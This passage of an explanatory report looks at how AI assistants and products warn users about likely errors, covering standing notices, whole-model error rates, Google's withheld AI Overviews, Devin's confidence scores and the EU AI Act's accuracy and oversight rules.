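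### Rewriting a vague warning

Suppose the local history assistant shows this warning on the station question:

> This answer may be inaccurate.

A user can't tell from this whether the risk is 2% or 60%, what might be wrong or how to check it. The same sentence would fit every answer the assistant gives. The deployer's graded results might support a more specific version:

> I'm not sure I can get this year right. I get about 4 in 10 questions like this wrong, often by giving the year a station closed to goods traffic instead of passengers. You could check the date in an old passenger timetable or ask the local archive.

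The new version gives the risk, the reason and a next step. "About 4 in 10 questions like this" is harder to misread than "60% confident" because it makes clear what the number counts. The user learns from the reason which mistake to look for, and could settle the question by checking the timetable. The warning can also appear before the answer, since it doesn't mention a particular year.

A risk score doesn't include the reason a query is likely to fail, so the deployer would have to look for one by reading a sample of the model's wrong answers. If those answers show no pattern, the warning should leave the reason out, because an invented one could lead users to check the wrong thing.

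Only part of this design has support from experiments.

| Design advice | Basis |
|---|---|
| Express doubt in the first person | Experiment: improved accuracy on medical questions in the study by Kim and colleagues |
| Match the strength of the wording to the risk | Experiment and simulation: Steyvers and colleagues found better estimates but no better decisions |
| Teach weak spots through practice | Experiment: helped on one of two tasks in the study by Mozannar and colleagues |
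| Say what a percentage counts | Judgement, drawn from the interviews by Warren and colleagues |
| Give a reason | Judgement |
| Name a next step | Judgement, with indirect support from the fake-review results of Cabrera and colleagues |
| Keep the warning short and limit it to common or serious failures | Judgement: Cabrera and colleagues derived this from earlier research, including work on alert fatigue, but didn't test it separately |
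| Show the warning before the answer | Judgement |

The specific version is also at least six times as long, and some users may not read it all. A deployer could show the first sentence by default and let users tap to see the rest, as most of the interviewees preferred for details about sources. But many users would never tap, so they would miss the next step, which is probably the part they need most. For the station question, a short version could keep both the risk and the next step: "I often get dates like this wrong. Check an old passenger timetable."

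## What developers tell users today

Someone who asks ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about the station today is unlikely to see such a specific warning. Their developers do tell users about errors, but mostly through fixed notices or figures for a whole model. Google also withholds AI answers from some searches without telling the user why. Devin, a coding agent, comes closest to giving an advance warning, because it rates its chances of success on each task before starting.

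### Standing notices

Every Gemini conversation carries the footnote "Gemini can make mistakes, so double-check it", according to BGR's *3 Uncomfortable Truths About Using Google Gemini*. Google adds in *Learn about responses from Gemini Apps* that people shouldn't rely on Gemini for medical, legal or financial advice. In *Does ChatGPT tell the truth?*, OpenAI asks users to verify quotes, data and technical information, and warns that the model may express high confidence in a wrong answer. In *Claude is providing incorrect or misleading responses. What's going on?*, Anthropic tells users not to treat Claude as their only source.

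These notices are accurate, but they are the same for every query, so they predict failures no better than chance (an AUROC of 0.5). They might still make people read more carefully, although the evidence for that from the law school questions was weak.

Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in 2025 that OpenAI would keep advising users to double-check answers until its models were provably more reliable than human experts in every domain, according to Free Press Journal's *Use ChatGPT As Second Opinion, Not Primary Source*.

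Some notices describe the kinds of query that are likely to fail. In *A family guide to help teens use AI responsibly*, OpenAI explains that hallucinations are more likely when a question is ambiguous, asks for very complex or specific details, or depends on recent information. The station question asks for a very specific detail, so a teenager who remembered the guide would have reason to check the answer. But the year the Second World War ended is also a very specific detail, and any current model will get it right. Cognition's rule of thumb for coding is that its product Devin can most likely do a task that would take the customer three hours or less. Both pieces of advice work like an assessor with very few features, except that users have to apply the advice themselves.

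For many searches about subjects such as health or money, Google's AI Overviews, the AI summaries above its search results, advise people to consult an expert or verify the information, according to Google's *AI Overviews and the AI Mode experiment in Search* (2025). This advice seems to depend on how much harm a mistake could do rather than how likely a mistake is.

### Error rates for a whole model

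Developers also publish error rates, usually in system cards, which describe a new model's tests and risks. OpenAI's *Factuality on ChatGPT Production Traffic (Browsing Enabled)*, a chart covering the GPT-5 models of 2025, gives the share of answers with at least one major incorrect claim. The share was 4.8% for the reasoning model gpt-5-thinking and 11.6% for the faster gpt-5-main, compared with 22.0% for o3 and 20.6% for GPT-4o, both older models.

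A user can't take 4.8% as the risk on any particular question. Suppose 1,000 people each ask an assistant one question. 900 ask everyday questions, which it gets wrong 1% of the time, and 100 ask about minor local history, which it gets wrong 41% of the time. That makes 50 errors, or 5% overall. This average is correct, but it is five times the error rate for everyday questions and about an eighth of the rate for local history.

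Figures for newer models can be even harder to apply. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test of the model on conversations in which users of earlier models had reported factual errors. OpenAI measured how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the reported one. The results are useful for comparing Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, which did substantially worse. But OpenAI chose these conversations because they were prone to errors, and it cautions that the error rates are much higher than in ordinary use.

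Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a different kind of figure. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) designed its AA-Omniscience benchmark to penalise wrong guesses but not abstentions. The firm's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not answer correctly:

$$\text{rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}.$$

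Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* puts the rate at 4% for Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon. The firm reported 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026).

A rate of 50% does not mean half the model's answers are wrong. The benchmark also has a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. The last three rows of this table follow from the first two.

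| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination rate | 11% | 50% |
| Net score | 54 | 48 |
| Questions answered correctly | about 59% | about 65% |
| Questions answered wrongly | about 5% | about 17% |
| Questions declined or partly right | about 37% | about 17% |

Opus answers more questions correctly but guesses more often when it lacks the answer. This could help a deployer choose between the two models, but it is much less useful to someone with one question. The hallucination rate covers only questions the model fails to answer correctly, and the user doesn't know whether theirs is one of them. Results also vary by subject. In an earlier 2026 version of the benchmark, Artificial Analysis found that models from three different laboratories led in its six subject areas.

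Journalists sometimes apply a benchmark's error rate to everyday use. Chandler (2026), in *Google AI Overviews*, reports on a test that the startup Oumi ran for *The New York Times*, using 4,326 Google searches with questions from SimpleQA. AI Overviews were accurate 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3. Chandler used Gemini 3's 9% error rate and Google's 5 trillion searches a year to estimate 225 billion false summaries. Since 9% of 5 trillion is 450 billion, Chandler seems to have assumed that about half of all searches show an overview. A bigger problem is that SimpleQA contains only questions that at least one AI model got wrong during screening, as The Decoder points out. Ordinary searches include many easier questions, so their error rate could be much lower.

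The system card for Gemini 3.5 Flash did not mention hallucinations, according to Mashable, although Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* lists Google Search's AI Mode among the products that use the model. A Google spokesperson told Mashable that the company planned to publish more about its newest models' safety evaluations.

### Decisions the user may not see

Some products treat queries differently depending on how hard they seem. In its 2025 system card for GPT-5, OpenAI described a router that sent queries to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, based on the type and complexity of the conversation, the tools it needed and whether the user had asked for careful thought. OpenAI trained the router partly on measured correctness, so its choices may have reflected something like a prediction of failure. But the company didn't publish a threshold or show users a score.

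ChatGPT can also search the web, and OpenAI turns this on by default. The company describes search as a way to find current or niche information, which would include the station's closing date, but its help page gives no rule for when a search starts. Users can tell from the citations that the model searched, but not how likely it was to be wrong without searching or how likely its answer is to be wrong now.

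Google's AI Overviews are the most widely used example of a system that declines to answer. Google said in March 2025 that more than a billion people used them, and that they were designed to appear only where they add something to ordinary results and where Google has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Google says that overviews may not appear for breaking news, and that it tries to keep them off highly sensitive, explicit or dangerous topics. It also tries to limit them in "data voids", where the web has little good information, which could easily include questions about when a small station closed.

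Google's rules for AI Mode, which gives longer answers and allows follow-up questions, were even closer to selective prediction. When Google began testing it in 2025, AI Mode would generally show ordinary search results unless there was high confidence that an AI answer would be helpful and of good quality. Google expected AI Mode to answer more questions as it improved.

Google has tightened its rules for AI Overviews after public mistakes. Google's *AI Overviews: About last week* (2024) responded to odd and wrong summaries that users had shared online. One summary drew on satire to answer "How many rocks should I eat?" because hardly any serious web page discusses the question. In January 2026, Google restricted overviews on certain health searches after an investigation by *The Guardian*, according to Wikipedia's article *AI Overviews*.

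Still, a missing overview is a poor warning, because overviews can be missing for reasons unrelated to accuracy. Robby Stein, a vice president at Google, says the company shows fewer overviews for types of search where people don't engage with them (Search Engine Journal, *Google: AI Overviews Show Less When Users Don't Engage*). People may ignore a correct summary because they wanted a shop's website, or engage with a wrong one because it is surprising. Google's *AI features and your website* notes that overviews often don't appear, so their absence would make few users suspicious.

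Outsiders can't check how well the system predicts failure, because Google doesn't disclose its confidence threshold, the share of searches that fall below it, or how often the withheld summaries would have been wrong. Google also doesn't say whether it judges confidence from the search alone, which would be an advance prediction, or generates a summary first and then discards it.

### A confidence score before the work starts

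In May 2025, Cognition added confidence scores to Devin, which writes and changes software on its own. A green, yellow or red symbol shows how likely Devin is to complete the task. The symbol appears at the start of a session, after Devin makes a plan, and whenever Devin answers a question about the code. Devin goes ahead if the score is green and otherwise waits for the user's approval.

Customers can also get scores without starting a session. In a project management tool such as Linear or Jira, they select tickets, which are written requests for fixes or features. Within a few minutes, Devin comments on each ticket with a score, a plan and any open questions. In Cognition's current instructions, green means Devin can handle the ticket alone. Yellow means it has specific questions, and the score often rises to green once someone answers them. Red means the ticket is probably better suited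 to a human engineer.

Devin warns users about a specific query before it starts the work, using colours that each correspond to a next step. It has to read the relevant code first, but a few minutes of reading may save hours of failed work.

The accuracy of the scores is harder to judge, because Cognition gives no success rates for each colour. It says only that the scores are "highly correlated with success" in its data. Without the rates, customers can't tell how far to trust a green score. If 90% of green tasks succeed, they could let Devin start without much supervision, but if only 60% do, they should review every result. Kaddour and colleagues independently tested similar forecasts and found that they ranked tasks only a little better than guessing.

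Cognition's records may also make the scores look more accurate than they are. If customers give most red tickets to engineers, the company rarely learns whether Devin would have succeeded on them. A yellow ticket that turns green after someone adds missing details is now an easier task, so Devin's success on it is little evidence that the first score was accurate. Cognition could check for both problems by letting Devin attempt a random sample of tickets of every colour and comparing the results with the original scores.

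OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't describe any advance warnings for ordinary questions in their help pages on errors in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In 2024, Google offered a "double-check" button in Gemini, but it worked only on finished answers. The button highlighted statements in green if Google Search found similar content and in orange if it found content that likely differed.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

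The EU's AI Act sets rules on accuracy and human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. These include many systems used in hiring, education and credit decisions, and AI in some regulated products. A general chatbot is not high-risk merely because it makes mistakes. The Act requires chatbots to make clear that people are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious, but this disclosure does not warn them about errors.

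Article 13 requires the provider, usually the company that developed the system, to supply instructions to the deployer, which under the Act means an organisation or person using the system professionally. The instructions must include the system's expected accuracy, how the provider measured it, and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

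Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, interpret its output and disregard or override it. The design must also let them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. These duties apply as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

These duties are not yet in force for high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses such as hiring and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products, as *The National Law Review* reported that month.

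A footnote such as "AI can make mistakes" would not satisfy Article 13, because it doesn't state the system's accuracy or the circumstances that lower it. But neither article explicitly requires a warning on each query. Suppose a hiring tool sorts 90% of applications correctly overall but only 75% of those written in Welsh. The provider would have to describe this weakness in the instructions, but Article 13 would not require the provider to mark each Welsh application.

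Article 14 is more open to interpretation. Training and a well-designed interface might be enough to keep a recruiter aware of the risk of relying too much on the tool. But if a recruiter handles hundreds of applications a day, a regulator could decide that a general reminder isn't effective and that the tool should flag risky cases. This is an interpretation, and regulators or courts may settle on a different one.

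The Act could still encourage research on failure prediction. A provider that trains an assessor may discover that long applications or certain job titles cause more errors. It then has a circumstance to disclose, even if it never shows anyone the assessor's scores. But the instructions go to the employer, so a rejected applicant might never see them.

### Why developers might hold back

OpenAI and Microsoft have each described a problem that applies to advance warnings, though neither was explaining a decision not to show them. When OpenAI launched ChatGPT in 2022, it explained that training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions that it could answer correctly. Microsoft's *Google Gemini*, a short design guide that uses Gemini's standing notice as an example, warns that measures against over-reliance can backfire and advises developers to test them with real users.

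Other reasons are inferences, though data support some of them. False alarms are probably the most serious problem. If 4.8% of answers contain a major error, as with gpt-5-thinking, only about 15% of the warnings from the fairly good predictor in the earlier example would be right. A company might reasonably choose to give no warnings rather than warnings that are usually wrong.

Warnings could also reduce use. In the medical experiment by Kim and colleagues, people who saw the system express doubt in the first person were less willing to use it again. A company that warned its users might lose some of them to a rival whose product was no more accurate but never expressed doubt. That would give every company a reason to wait for others to add warnings first, though there is no direct evidence that this has influenced any of them.

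The main cost is probably maintenance, since a developer has to grade new answers after every model update, in every subject and language it wants to cover. Legal risk may also matter, because a stored score showing that the company expected a particular answer to be wrong could be used against it in court if a user relied on that answer and was harmed.

Cognition may show scores because its situation is different. A failed coding task is expensive for its customers, who notice the failure and can usually give the ticket to a colleague instead. When a chatbot gets a station's closing date wrong, the user deals with the consequences later, and the company may never find out.
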